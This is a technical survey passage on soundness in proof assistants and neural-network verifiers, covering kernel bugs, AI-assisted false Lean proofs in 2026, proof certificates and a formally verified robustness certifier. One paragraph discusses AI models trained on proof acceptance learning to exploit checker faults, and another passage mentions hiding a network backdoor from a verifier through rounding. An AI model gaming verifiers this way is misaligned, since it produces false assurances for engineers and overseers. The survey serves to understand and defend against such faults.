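In an SMT solver, a mistake in almost any part of the code that simplifies or splits formulas can cause a false "unsat". Proof assistants confine this risk to a kernel, a comparatively small program that checks every proof. The design goes back to LCF, a prover from the 1970s.

HOL Light and Isabelle follow it most directly. They store theorems as a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. One such function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns "q". A large automated procedure may search for a proof in any way, but it has to call the kernel for each step to produce a theorem. A procedure with a bug may fail or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel is correct.

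In Rocq and Lean, automated procedures construct a complete proof as a data object, and the kernel checks all of it. Anyone can save the object and check it again with another program.

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code. The kernels of Rocq and Lean are many times longer because their logics include definitions of new data types and rules for running programs inside a proof. No kernel of any size can detect a wrong specification.

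### Soundness bugs in kernels

Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) report in *Coq Coq Correct!* that Coq, now called Rocq, has averaged about one critical kernel bug a year. They consider the underlying theory reliable and attribute the bugs to the complexity of an efficient implementation, whose parts depend on unwritten assumptions that later changes can break. Rocq's developers keep a public list of these bugs that gives the versions affected and estimates how likely someone is to trigger each bug by accident. One listed bug affected data types with more than 256 constructors, the basic forms that a value of the type can take. A fast evaluator inside the kernel confused some of these constructors with one another, much as an overflowing integer wraps around to a smaller value.

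Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described one in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Isabelle rejects circular definitions, but its check missed those that passed through a type. Their example defines a type T whose elements are "true" and the value of c, then defines c as "T has more than one element". If c is true, T has only one element, so c must be false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c must be true. From this contradiction a user could prove any statement, including that an unsafe aircraft is safe. Isabelle's developers later extended the check to cover such definitions.

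Nobody seems to have counted how many good-faith proofs kernel bugs have invalidated. The best-known cases are contradictions that people built to demonstrate a bug, and an engineer describing a controller would be unlikely to write the circular definition used in Isabelle. This offers some reassurance about proofs written in good faith, but less about proofs whose author, human or machine, is looking for anything the kernel will accept.

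### False proofs produced with AI in 2026

Several people found faults in Lean with the help of AI systems in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

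Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

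The developers' analysis, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. The proof was constructed so that the old nanoda wrongly accepted the part that Lean never inspected. Someone had reported nanoda's fault shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

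Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a short version of the false proof. They class the fault as an error in the program, not in Lean's logic. Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what a user types, would have rejected the definition, so nobody could have triggered the bug by writing normal Lean. However, using comparator did not protect against the bug, as Lean's developers warned in their release note of 28 July.

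A wider review of the kernel followed. The notes for the 10 August release list twelve kernel changes. Lean describes five as fixes for soundness bugs or issues, including the two from July, and a sixth as a possible soundness fix. Two of the five problems also affected users of comparator.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which presented a very short, meaningless proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company had found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, in a low-level function that extracts parts of a text, so a correct kernel alone would not have prevented it.

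The Collatz case shows the limits of using a second checker. Two checkers with unrelated faults will rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but someone who knows a fault in each can build a proof that exploits both. A second checker still makes this harder, because such a proof needs two faults instead of one. Lean's developers also run a public website where anyone can submit a kernel and compare it with the others.

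Training could create the same pressure without a human attacker. If AI developers reward a model whenever a proof assistant accepts its proof, the model may learn to exploit the assistant's faults. Max, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, has bet that this will happen with Lean, and thinks it may have happened already, since it is unclear whether OpenAI was deliberately looking for all the soundness bugs it reported. Lean's release notes neither confirm nor refute this forecast. Even so, a proof written by an AI system needs a stricter check than one that a colleague wrote in good faith.

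### A small core for cyber-physical systems

KeYmaera X applies the small-kernel design to cyber-physical systems, in which a program controls something that moves continuously, such as a car or an aircraft. Nathan Fulton, André Platzer and colleagues presented it in 2015. Its core has about 1,700 lines of code, whereas its predecessor, KeYmaera, had tens of thousands of lines in which an error could make a proof unsound.

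Consider a car at position x with speed v that brakes at a constant rate b before an obstacle at position m. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), so it stops in time if

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. KeYmaera X describes the motion with differential equations, x′ = v and v′ = −b, and shows that the condition above stays true for as long as the car brakes. Since the left side is never negative, x never passes m.

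The core contains a fixed list of axioms, some of them about differential equations, and a rule for substituting particular expressions into them. Search procedures outside the core decide which axioms to use. As in HOL Light, an error in a search procedure can make a proof attempt fail but can't create a false theorem.

Such a proof usually ends with questions of pure arithmetic, such as whether one inequality between real numbers implies another. KeYmaera X sends these to an external program such as Mathematica or Z3 and normally accepts the answer. The trusted base of a typical proof is therefore much larger than the 1,700 lines, and a wrong "unsat" from Z3 could let KeYmaera X prove a false theorem about the car.

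*Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (Brandon Bohrer and colleagues, 2017) proves in both Isabelle and Coq that the axioms and rules of the prover's logic are sound. These proofs rule out a mistake in the logic on paper, but they do not cover the arithmetic programs or the core's code, or show that a real car brakes at the rate b.

### Verifying the checkers

A proof assistant can also help to verify a kernel, including its own. People sometimes object that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this impossible. The theorem concerns a logical theory T whose axioms a program can list and which includes basic arithmetic. If T is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction, then T cannot prove the statement

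Con(T): "no proof in T ends in a contradiction".

A prover based on T therefore cannot prove, without further assumptions, that everything its own kernel accepts is true, because that would imply Con(T). The theorem does not rule out proving the weaker claim that the kernel's code accepts a proof only if the rules of T allow it. Such a result would have prevented the Collatz fault, which was a departure from Lean's rules. A prover can also prove Con(T) if the user adds a stronger axiom, or prove the consistency of a weaker theory.

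In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used HOL Light to prove that a version of its own logic is consistent. That version omits the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite set exists. After adding an axiom that a much larger set exists, he proved the full logic consistent. His proofs covered a description of the kernel's code but not the compiler. Candle, a later version of HOL Light, addresses the compiler as well because it is built on CakeML, whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof.

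MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is the corresponding project for Rocq. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic and proved it correct inside Rocq. They had to assume that every computation in the logic terminates. That assumption implies the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove the assumption on its own. The checker also left out some of Rocq's features, so it would not catch a bug in the parts of the kernel that handle them.

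Mario Carneiro began similar work for Lean with Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. It can check Lean's main mathematical library, but the proof of its correctness was incomplete when he presented it in 2024. Lean4Lean also had the Collatz fault, because its handling of the data types in question was translated from the official kernel. Rewriting a program in another language does not make it independent if the new version copies the same reasoning. Nanoda, whose author wrote that part separately, did not have the fault.

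Using a kernel to check the proof of its own correctness is still circular, since a faulty kernel might accept a false proof. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because the proof would have to trigger exactly the fault it was supposed to rule out. Checking the proof in a different system reduces the risk further.

### Where verified systems fail

The proof tool is only one part of the trusted base. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs to learn which parts fail in practice. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even if messages or machines fail. The proofs for IronFleet use Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, and those for the other two systems, Verdi and Chapar, use Coq.

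By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The proofs covered the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and the study found no errors in them. Such errors are common in unverified systems of this kind, so the proofs were worth the effort. Most of the bugs occurred where verified code met unverified code, for example because the proof assumed something about files or messages that the surrounding code did not guarantee.

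An autonomous aircraft has many such interfaces between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof about its controller may assume that position estimates arrive at a fixed rate and in metres, but unverified code delivers those estimates. Judging by these three systems, that code deserves more testing than the prover's kernel.

The numbers come from only three systems, though, and they partly reflect where auditors can find bugs most easily, since reading a few hundred lines of connecting code takes less time than searching Z3 for a false "unsat". The consequences also differ, because an error in the code that writes to disk harms one system, whereas a soundness bug in a solver may affect every program verified with it.

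A 2026 audit of lean-zip, a compression program written and verified in Lean, supports the same conclusion. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the main result, which is that the application code produced no memory errors in 105 million test runs, with heavy use of the AI model Claude. The audit also found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in lean-zip's code for reading archives, which used a size given in the file without checking it. The other, as kirancodes.me explains, was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A crafted 156-byte file could make the program write beyond the memory reserved for it. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

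People sometimes disagree about what counts as a bug in verified software. In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both sides can be right if the faults lay in unverified parts of the same libraries. An engineer who installs such a library gets both the verified and the unverified code, and can't tell from the word "verified" alone which parts it covers.

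## Certificates that a separate program can check

The kernel of a proof assistant can confirm a proof without users having to trust the procedure that found it. A neural network verifier can offer the same protection if it writes a proof certificate for every UNSAT verdict. Finding the proof may take a large program hours, but a much simpler program can check it. If a verdict is false, a correct checker rejects every certificate for it, whatever bug caused the error.

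### Proofs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers, which decide whether a purely logical formula can be true, have written such certificates for more than a decade. Their input is a list of clauses, like the formulas behind the SAT ReLU benchmark. The usual proof format, DRAT, lists new clauses one at a time and ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Take the four clauses

a or b; a or not b; not a or b; not a or not b.

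These clauses have no solution, and a two-line proof shows it. The first line is the clause "a" and the second is the empty clause. To check the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the third and fourth clauses also force b to be both true and false, which justifies the empty clause. The checker doesn't need to search, because each step follows from the clauses it already has.

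The main track of the annual SAT Competition began requiring DRAT proofs in the mid-2010s, so a solver can no longer earn credit there by guessing "unsatisfiable". Researchers have also proved checkers correct in ACL2, Coq and Isabelle, and they used the CakeML compiler to prove another, cake_lpr, correct down to its machine code. An unverified program usually adds hints to the proof showing which earlier clauses each line needs, and the verified checker follows them. A mistake in the hints can only make the checker reject the proof.

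The drawback is size. In 2016 a SAT solver's proof of a theorem about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes.

### Multipliers that expose a contradiction

Verifying a neural network involves arithmetic as well as logic, so the certificates must cover both. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear constraints, to certify the arithmetic. They added certificates to the verifier Marabou and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could prove its UNSAT verdicts.

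Suppose a problem consists of linear equations whose right-hand sides are zero, and each variable xᵢ lies between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. The certificate gives one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results, which produces a single equation Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0. The left side is at most

(sum of cᵢuᵢ where cᵢ > 0) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ where cᵢ < 0).

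If this maximum is negative, the left side cannot be zero, so the problem has no solution. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution.

The earlier function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2, shows what a checker reads. To prove f(x) ≤ 1.5, the verifier looks for an output y ≥ 1.5. (Solvers of linear problems don't handle strict inequalities, so the query includes y = 1.5.) Since x is never negative, ReLU(x) is just x. Let b be the input of the other neuron and r its output. Then

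E₁: x − 1 − b = 0,
E₂: x − r − y = 0.

The verifier splits on whether the neuron outputs zero or passes its input through. The second case adds the equation E₃: r − b = 0.

| Case | Extra facts | Multipliers | Resulting equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | b ≤ 0, r = 0 | −1 for E₁, 1 for E₂ | 1 + b − r − y = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| x ≥ 1 | b ≥ 0, r = b | −1 for E₁, 1 for E₂, 1 for E₃ | 1 − y = 0 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

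In both cases y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The checker confirms this with a few additions, and the check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

In the first section, a faulty subtraction rule led a verifier to claim falsely that g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x) never exceeds 0.5 on [0,1]. Both neurons pass their inputs through on this interval, so the equations reduce to 2x − 1 − y = 0, with y between 0.5 and 1. The left side has a maximum of 0.5 when multiplied by 1, and 2 when multiplied by −1. Other multipliers only scale these maxima, so none can make the maximum negative, and the faulty verifier could not have produced a certificate that passes.

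### Trees of cases, and lemmas

For a larger network, the certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split on one neuron, and each leaf holds the multipliers for one case. The checker tests every leaf and confirms that every split covers both states of its neuron. When Zhou and colleagues made verifiers discard a third of their new cases, SoundnessBench did not detect the fault, but a checker would have found the missing branches.

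Verifiers also tighten the bounds on individual neurons, often many thousands of times. Storing a proof of every tightening would waste memory, because most tightenings are not used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound.

Some tighter bounds follow from the shape of ReLU and cannot be derived by adding equations. If r = ReLU(b) and the verifier proves that r ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5, since b is never greater than r. The certificate records this step as a lemma containing the multipliers that prove r ≤ 5 and the name of the rule that then gives b ≤ 5. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

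The method covers ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions, such as max pooling. In 2022 the team left curved functions like Tanh and Sigmoid to future work. Marabou's false proofs on SoundnessBench were on Tanh networks and transformers, which these certificates would not have covered.

### The first results on aircraft collision avoidance

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on 180 problems from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. It returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The certificates for these results had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected 77. The rejected leaves were spread over 16 problems, so only 97 of the 113 UNSAT results had a complete certificate.

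A verdict can still be true when a leaf is rejected. The team passed each of the 77 cases to the SMT solver cvc5, which found in less than 20 seconds per case that none had a solution. Rounding in Marabou's multipliers probably caused the rejections. An SMT solver that writes its own proofs could supply the missing parts of the certificate, so the user would not have to trust that solver either.

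Producing certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking one was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But the team had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, and the 5.7 per cent doesn't seem to include the extra time needed without them. In 2024, *Marabou 2.0* still described proof production as working with only some of the tool's features.

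Memory was a larger problem in later tests. A team that included some of the same researchers reran 180 ACAS Xu problems with 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for each, and the version of Marabou that produces certificates ran out of memory on 57.

### Removing lemmas that the proof does not need

That rerun was part of an effort to make certificates smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts at a leaf and traces the lemmas its contradiction depends on, directly or through other lemmas. Marabou can delete all other lemmas as soon as it has finished the relevant part of the tree.

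A second step uses the slack in each contradiction. In the case x ≤ 1 above, the left side is at most −0.5. Suppose the bound b ≤ 0 came from a lemma and b ≤ 0.3 was already known without it. Dropping the lemma would raise the maximum to −0.2, which is still negative, so the proof would still hold.

The table gives averages for the variant that first tries to drop lemmas with many dependencies. A proof step is a leaf or a lemma.

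| Benchmark | Proof steps before | Proof steps after | Checking time before (s) | Checking time after (s) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | +8.4% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | +20.2% |
| CORA (images of digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 | +10.0% |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.4% |
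| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +7.3% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +8.1% |

Checking a certificate can take a long time even when the check is simple. On the CORA problems, verification averaged 1,278 seconds, and checking the original certificates took longer. Minimising the certificates reduced checking time to about a quarter of verification time.

Tracing dependencies alone gave most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, it worked better than either of the more thorough variants. None of the problems ran out of memory, although 29 reached the time limit, and the number of UNSAT verdicts rose from 82 to 107.

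An error in this pruning cannot produce a false proof, because the checker processes only the pruned certificate. Such an error can, however, cause a valid proof to be lost. Read literally, the published pseudocode may remove lemmas until the largest value of the left side is exactly zero, but Farkas's lemma requires a negative number. A checker that tests for a negative number would reject the resulting leaf.

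Pruning probably cannot make every certificate short. A counterexample is short evidence that a property is violated. Isac and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that equally short evidence for every UNSAT verdict would prove that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most computer scientists believe that they differ.

The encoding also affects whether a proof needs a split. Marabou now adds a variable a = r − b for each ReLU neuron, and a is never negative because a ReLU's output is never less than its input. For f, this gives the equation r − b − a = 0 in both cases. Adding it to E₂ − E₁ leaves 1 − a − y = 0, which is impossible because the left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The verifier can therefore prove the property with three multipliers and no split.

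### Proving the property on a smaller network

Replacing the network with a smaller one can also shorten a certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method from the verifier CORA that merges neurons with similar ranges. The method removes the merged neurons and gives the next layer an interval that covers all their possible contributions.

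Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.4, 0.5] and [0.45, 0.55], and a neuron in the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and subtracts the second. The contribution of the pair lies in

[0.8, 1.0] − [0.45, 0.55] = [0.25, 0.55].

The smaller network replaces the two neurons with this interval. Its outputs include every output of the original network and perhaps others, so any property that holds for all its outputs also holds for the original.

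The certificate then has two parts. One shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and Marabou can already produce such proofs. The other shows that the smaller network covers the original. Without the second part, a mistake in the merging could cause a false proof. For example, the faulty subtraction rule from the first section would have given [0.35, 0.45] here and left out values that the two neurons can produce.

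The proposed procedure first runs any fast verifier on the smaller network without producing proofs. If that verifier finds a violation that the original network does not share, the procedure makes the smaller network more detailed and tries again. It generates a certificate only after an UNSAT verdict, which avoids spending time on proofs for failed attempts. Elboher and colleagues call the paper work in progress and leave the evaluation for later, so it is not yet clear how much shorter the certificates would be.

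### Fast verifiers and graphics cards

Marabou's certificates record its search, which ran on a single processor in each experiment in the minimisation study. Ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition ran on machines with a graphics card, and the leading ones use the card to compute bounds for many cases at once. Elboher and colleagues note that verifiers have to switch off any optimisation that their proof mechanism does not support.

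Results on the safeNLP benchmark give a rough idea of the difference. No version of the certificate-producing Marabou proved the property in more than 219 of 1,080 problems, with two and a half hours and two gigabytes of memory for each. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT proved 390 on a graphics card, with a limit of 20 seconds each. The two sets of 1,080 problems may not be identical, and the hardware was very different, so certificates account for only part of the gap.

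Bound propagation could produce certificates in principle. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For example, if an input b is between −1 and 1, the output lies on or below the line (b + 1)/2. A checker can confirm this by comparing the line with the ReLU at both ends of the range, because ReLU bends only upwards. The checker would also need a proof that b stays within the range. Isac and colleagues list support for such certificates as future work in the minimisation paper and expect it to be harder than their work so far. A curved function such as Tanh would need a more careful argument about its enclosing lines.

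*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the verifier NeuralSAT, discussed proof generation as future work. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT developers Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, later proposed a proof format that is not tied to one verifier. The format records the tree of cases, with each case given as a pattern of active and inactive neurons. A verifier can run its search on a graphics card by any method, as long as it reports how it divided the problem.

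For f, such a certificate would contain only the split on the second neuron. Leaving out the multipliers makes the certificate smaller, but the checker must then prove that each leaf has no solution. If it calls a commercial solver such as Gurobi to do this, that solver becomes part of the trusted base again. However, the leaves are much simpler problems than the original, and a cautious user could send them to a solver that computes with exact fractions.

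### Exact and floating-point checking

A verifier can search in floating-point arithmetic and still produce a valid certificate. In the case x ≥ 1 above, suppose that rounding had turned the third multiplier from 1 into 0.999. The sum would become

1 + 0.001b − 0.001r − y = 0.

Since b is at most 1 and r is at least 0, the left side is at most 1 + 0.001 − 1.5 = −0.499, so these multipliers also prove the contradiction. Small errors in the multipliers matter only when the contradiction holds by a very small margin.

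Errors in the checker's own arithmetic are more serious. Suppose the largest value of the left side is 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5. This equals 0.5, so there is no contradiction. A checker that adds from left to right in double precision rounds away the 1, gets −0.5 and accepts a false proof. Zombori and colleagues used this kind of cancellation to hide their backdoor from MIPVerify, and a floating-point checker might accept a false proof about a similar network.

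In 2022, Isac and colleagues proposed treating their checker as trusted code, arguing that it is simple and avoids division. Marabou's built-in checker is part of the same C++ program as the verifier, so the two may share bugs as well as rounding errors.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), by Remi Desmartin and colleagues, describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The replacement computes with exact numbers. Theorems proved in Imandra justify its test of the multipliers at each leaf, and it also follows the structure of the tree to check that the splits are correct.

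The Imandra checker does not yet cover the bound-tightening lemmas in Marabou's certificates, though in 2025 Isac and colleagues planned to add them. These lemmas make up most of a typical certificate. On ACAS Xu, minimisation removed 82 per cent of the proof steps, and it removes only lemmas, so at least 82 per cent of the original steps were lemmas. Until the checker is extended, users must choose between a verified checker for simpler certificates and an unverified one for those Marabou normally produces.

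Exact fractions can be slow because their numerators and denominators grow with each operation. Directed rounding is faster. The checker rounds up at every step when computing the maximum, and accepts the leaf only if the result is negative. This can reject a valid leaf whose contradiction is very narrow, but it cannot accept an invalid one as long as the rounding code is correct.

### Rounding in the deployed network

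Even an exact checker confirms only a statement about the network in real arithmetic. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers assume this ideal mathematical version. A certificate therefore protects against rounding errors in the verifier but does not provide what Szász and colleagues call practical soundness.

A certificate based on Farkas's lemma could cover both. FMIPVerify loosens its equations by a bound on the rounding error, and the same method works here. Suppose rounding can change the output of f by at most 0.1. Equation E₂ becomes x − r − y + e = 0, with e between −0.1 and 0.1. The largest value of the left side rises from −0.5 to −0.4 in both cases, which is still negative, so the same multipliers still prove the property.

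The checker would also need evidence that 0.1 is a correct error bound for the machine that runs the network. Murray's theory, checked in Rocq, supplies such bounds for certain operations and number formats. Combining the two lines of work looks feasible for small networks in single precision, but in half precision the error bounds may be so wide that no contradiction remains.

### Certificates in the 2026 competition

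VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026. Ladner and colleagues write that research on proof generation is growing but still call mandatory UNSAT proofs "a longer term goal".

None of the thirteen teams mentioned certificates in the descriptions they submitted. That includes the teams behind the four highest-placed tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, even though NeuralSAT's developers have published a proof format. Marabou, which has the longest record of producing certificates, did not enter in 2025 or 2026. The organisers accepted 13,202 UNSAT verdicts on the regular track in 2026 without checking a proof for any of them.

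Certificates would help most on benchmarks where nobody can find a counterexample. For example, valid certificates for ACT's 200 vision transformer verdicts would settle the doubt about them without the need for a rival tool. Tools would also no longer gain an advantage by guessing, since a tool like SobolBox could not back up its UNSAT verdicts with a proof.

Current formats are not ready for that role. Vision transformers contain operations that Marabou's certificates do not cover, and on larger networks the files may be too big to store. The competition's organisers already find it expensive to run every tool on rented machines, and checking certificates would add to the cost. They could begin with a separate track for certified verdicts on small ReLU networks, much as the SAT Competition had tracks for certified answers before its main track required proofs. ACAS Xu and safeNLP would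 be good benchmarks to start with, because Marabou has already produced certificates for both.

### What the user still has to trust

With a certificate, users no longer have to trust the search that produced the result, including the choice of splits, the numerical solver and the code for graphics cards. They still have to trust the checker, the compiler that builds it and the hardware that runs it. A proof in Imandra reduces the risk of an error in the checker's logic, but it depends on Imandra's own prover, and the previous section described faults in comparable tools.

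Errors can also remain in the code that reads the network. Because of its average-pooling fault, auto_LiRPA in effect computed bounds for a different network. If a verifier with this fault wrote the equations for the certificate, every leaf could be correct and the checker would accept a proof about the wrong network. The checker therefore has to build the equations itself from the network file, preferably with code that the verifier does not use.

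Isac and colleagues require the checker to compare the certificate with the initial query. But in the version of Marabou they tested, a preprocessing step simplified the problem before proof production began, and no proof covered that step. The worked example above makes this kind of simplification when it replaces ReLU(x) with x, which is correct because x is never negative. If the input range had been [−1, 2], the replacement would have been wrong, and the multipliers would not have revealed the error.

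Finally, the user has to trust the two input files. An engineer may verify one version of a network and install another, or write the property with the wrong limit for the taxiway. A cryptographic fingerprint of each file, stored with the certificate, would let anyone confirm that the proof applies to the installed network and the recorded property. The people who wrote the requirement would still have to check that the property is the right one.

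## Verifiers proved correct by machine

A certificate confirms only one verdict, so each new verdict needs its own. Researchers can instead prove once that a verifier never issues a false proof for any network or input, and have a machine check that argument.

A proof that a verifier is correct may cover its algorithm or the code that runs. If it covers only the algorithm, the code can still contain programming mistakes. A proof about the code rules those out too, but it takes far more work.

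In 2021 Leino and colleagues published a certifier based on the Lipschitz check described earlier. It certifies an input as robust if the winning class's lead exceeds L × ε, so it can issue false proofs if it underestimates L. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the certifier's method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so even a bug-free implementation could underestimate it. They also found two bugs in the code.

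The first bug came from a precaution against dividing by zero. To rescale a vector to length 1, the code divided it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. In a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector has length 10⁻¹⁰, so rescaling gives it a length of about 0.09, and the estimate of L is too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this on an ordinary MNIST network by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which hardly affects the true L. The certifier then certified 98.42 per cent of the test images as correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, about five times the usual disturbance. Attacks produced counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

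The second bug occurred when all classes had the same score. The code left all of them out of the comparison instead of only the winner, so it certified the input for any ε. But a tied input lies on the boundary between labels, where the slightest disturbance can change the result. A pen-and-paper proof of the method would not have exposed either bug.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against conditions written alongside it. Their theorem covers any network N and input v. If the program certifies the output N(v) for a disturbance ε, then

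every input u with ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε has the same highest-scoring class as v,

where ‖v − u‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. The program works in four steps.

1. For each layer except the last, find an upper bound on its operator norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so this step can ignore it.
2. Multiply these bounds together.
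3. For each pair of classes, subtract one class's weights in the last layer from the other's, and multiply the length of the difference by the product from step 2. The result is L for that pair.
4. Certify an output if the winning class leads every other class by more than that pair's L × ε.

Only the fourth step has to run for every output. For example, a network's first layer might multiply its two inputs by 3 and 4 and apply ReLU, and its last layer might return the two values as scores. The first layer stretches a vector by a factor of at most 4. The last layer's weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference has length √2, so L is 4√2, or about 5.66. At the input (1, 0.5) the scores are 3 and 2, and the program certifies any ε below 1/5.66, or about 0.177. The label changes at a distance of 0.2, so the certified limit is slightly lower than it could be.

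For large matrices, the first step needs repeated approximation. Leino and colleagues used the power method, which repeatedly turns a vector towards the direction of greatest stretch and measures how far it is stretched. Since no vector is stretched by more than the maximum, the estimate never exceeds the true value. The verified program uses Gram iteration, which replaces the matrix M with MᵀM in each round. After n rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes n further square roots. In exact arithmetic, the result is never below the true value. The table shows both methods on the example's first layer, where the true value is 4 and the power method starts from the vector (1, 1).

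| Rounds | Gram iteration | Power method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.000 | 3.536 |
| 1 | 4.285 | 3.784 |
| 2 | 4.048 | 3.920 |
| 3 | 4.002 | 3.973 |

The program computes with exact fractions, which would gain more and more digits each round. It therefore rescales the matrix each time, truncates every entry to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on the error this causes. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above.

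Tobler and colleagues ran the program on a laptop. The last two columns refer to each network's 10,000 test images.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Time to compute L | Certified robust | Certified by the unverified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 in 8 layers | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 in 12 layers | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 in 8 layers | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% |

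After that, checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The verified program certifies almost as many images as the unverified one. On MNIST, attacks failed to change the label of 97.46 per cent of the images, so at most 1.72 per cent of the images were robust but not certified.

These results depend on networks trained to keep L small. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU layers without biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's sum. The CIFAR-10 network was only 57.7 per cent accurate, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced networks trained for this kind of certification.

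### What the Dafny proof takes for granted

Dafny relies on Z3, so a false "unsat" from Z3 could lead Dafny to accept a faulty program. Tobler and colleagues also gave Dafny several textbook results as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about operator norms. Dafny does not check axioms, so it would have accepted a misstated one.

The proof covers the Dafny source code, so users still have to trust the compiler that translates it and the code that handles the fractions. Kohlen and colleagues extended their interval-iteration proof down to an LLVM program, which leaves less of the translation unverified.

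The theorem's largest assumption is that the network computes N(v) and N(u) exactly, but the network a user runs rounds its results. Murray's later certifier accounts for this rounding, but its code, unlike the earlier certifier's, is unverified and could still contain a coding error.

### Checking bound-propagation rules automatically

Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. For a large, fast-changing library such as auto_LiRPA, that may be too much. An option that takes less effort is to verify only the mathematical rules for computing bounds.

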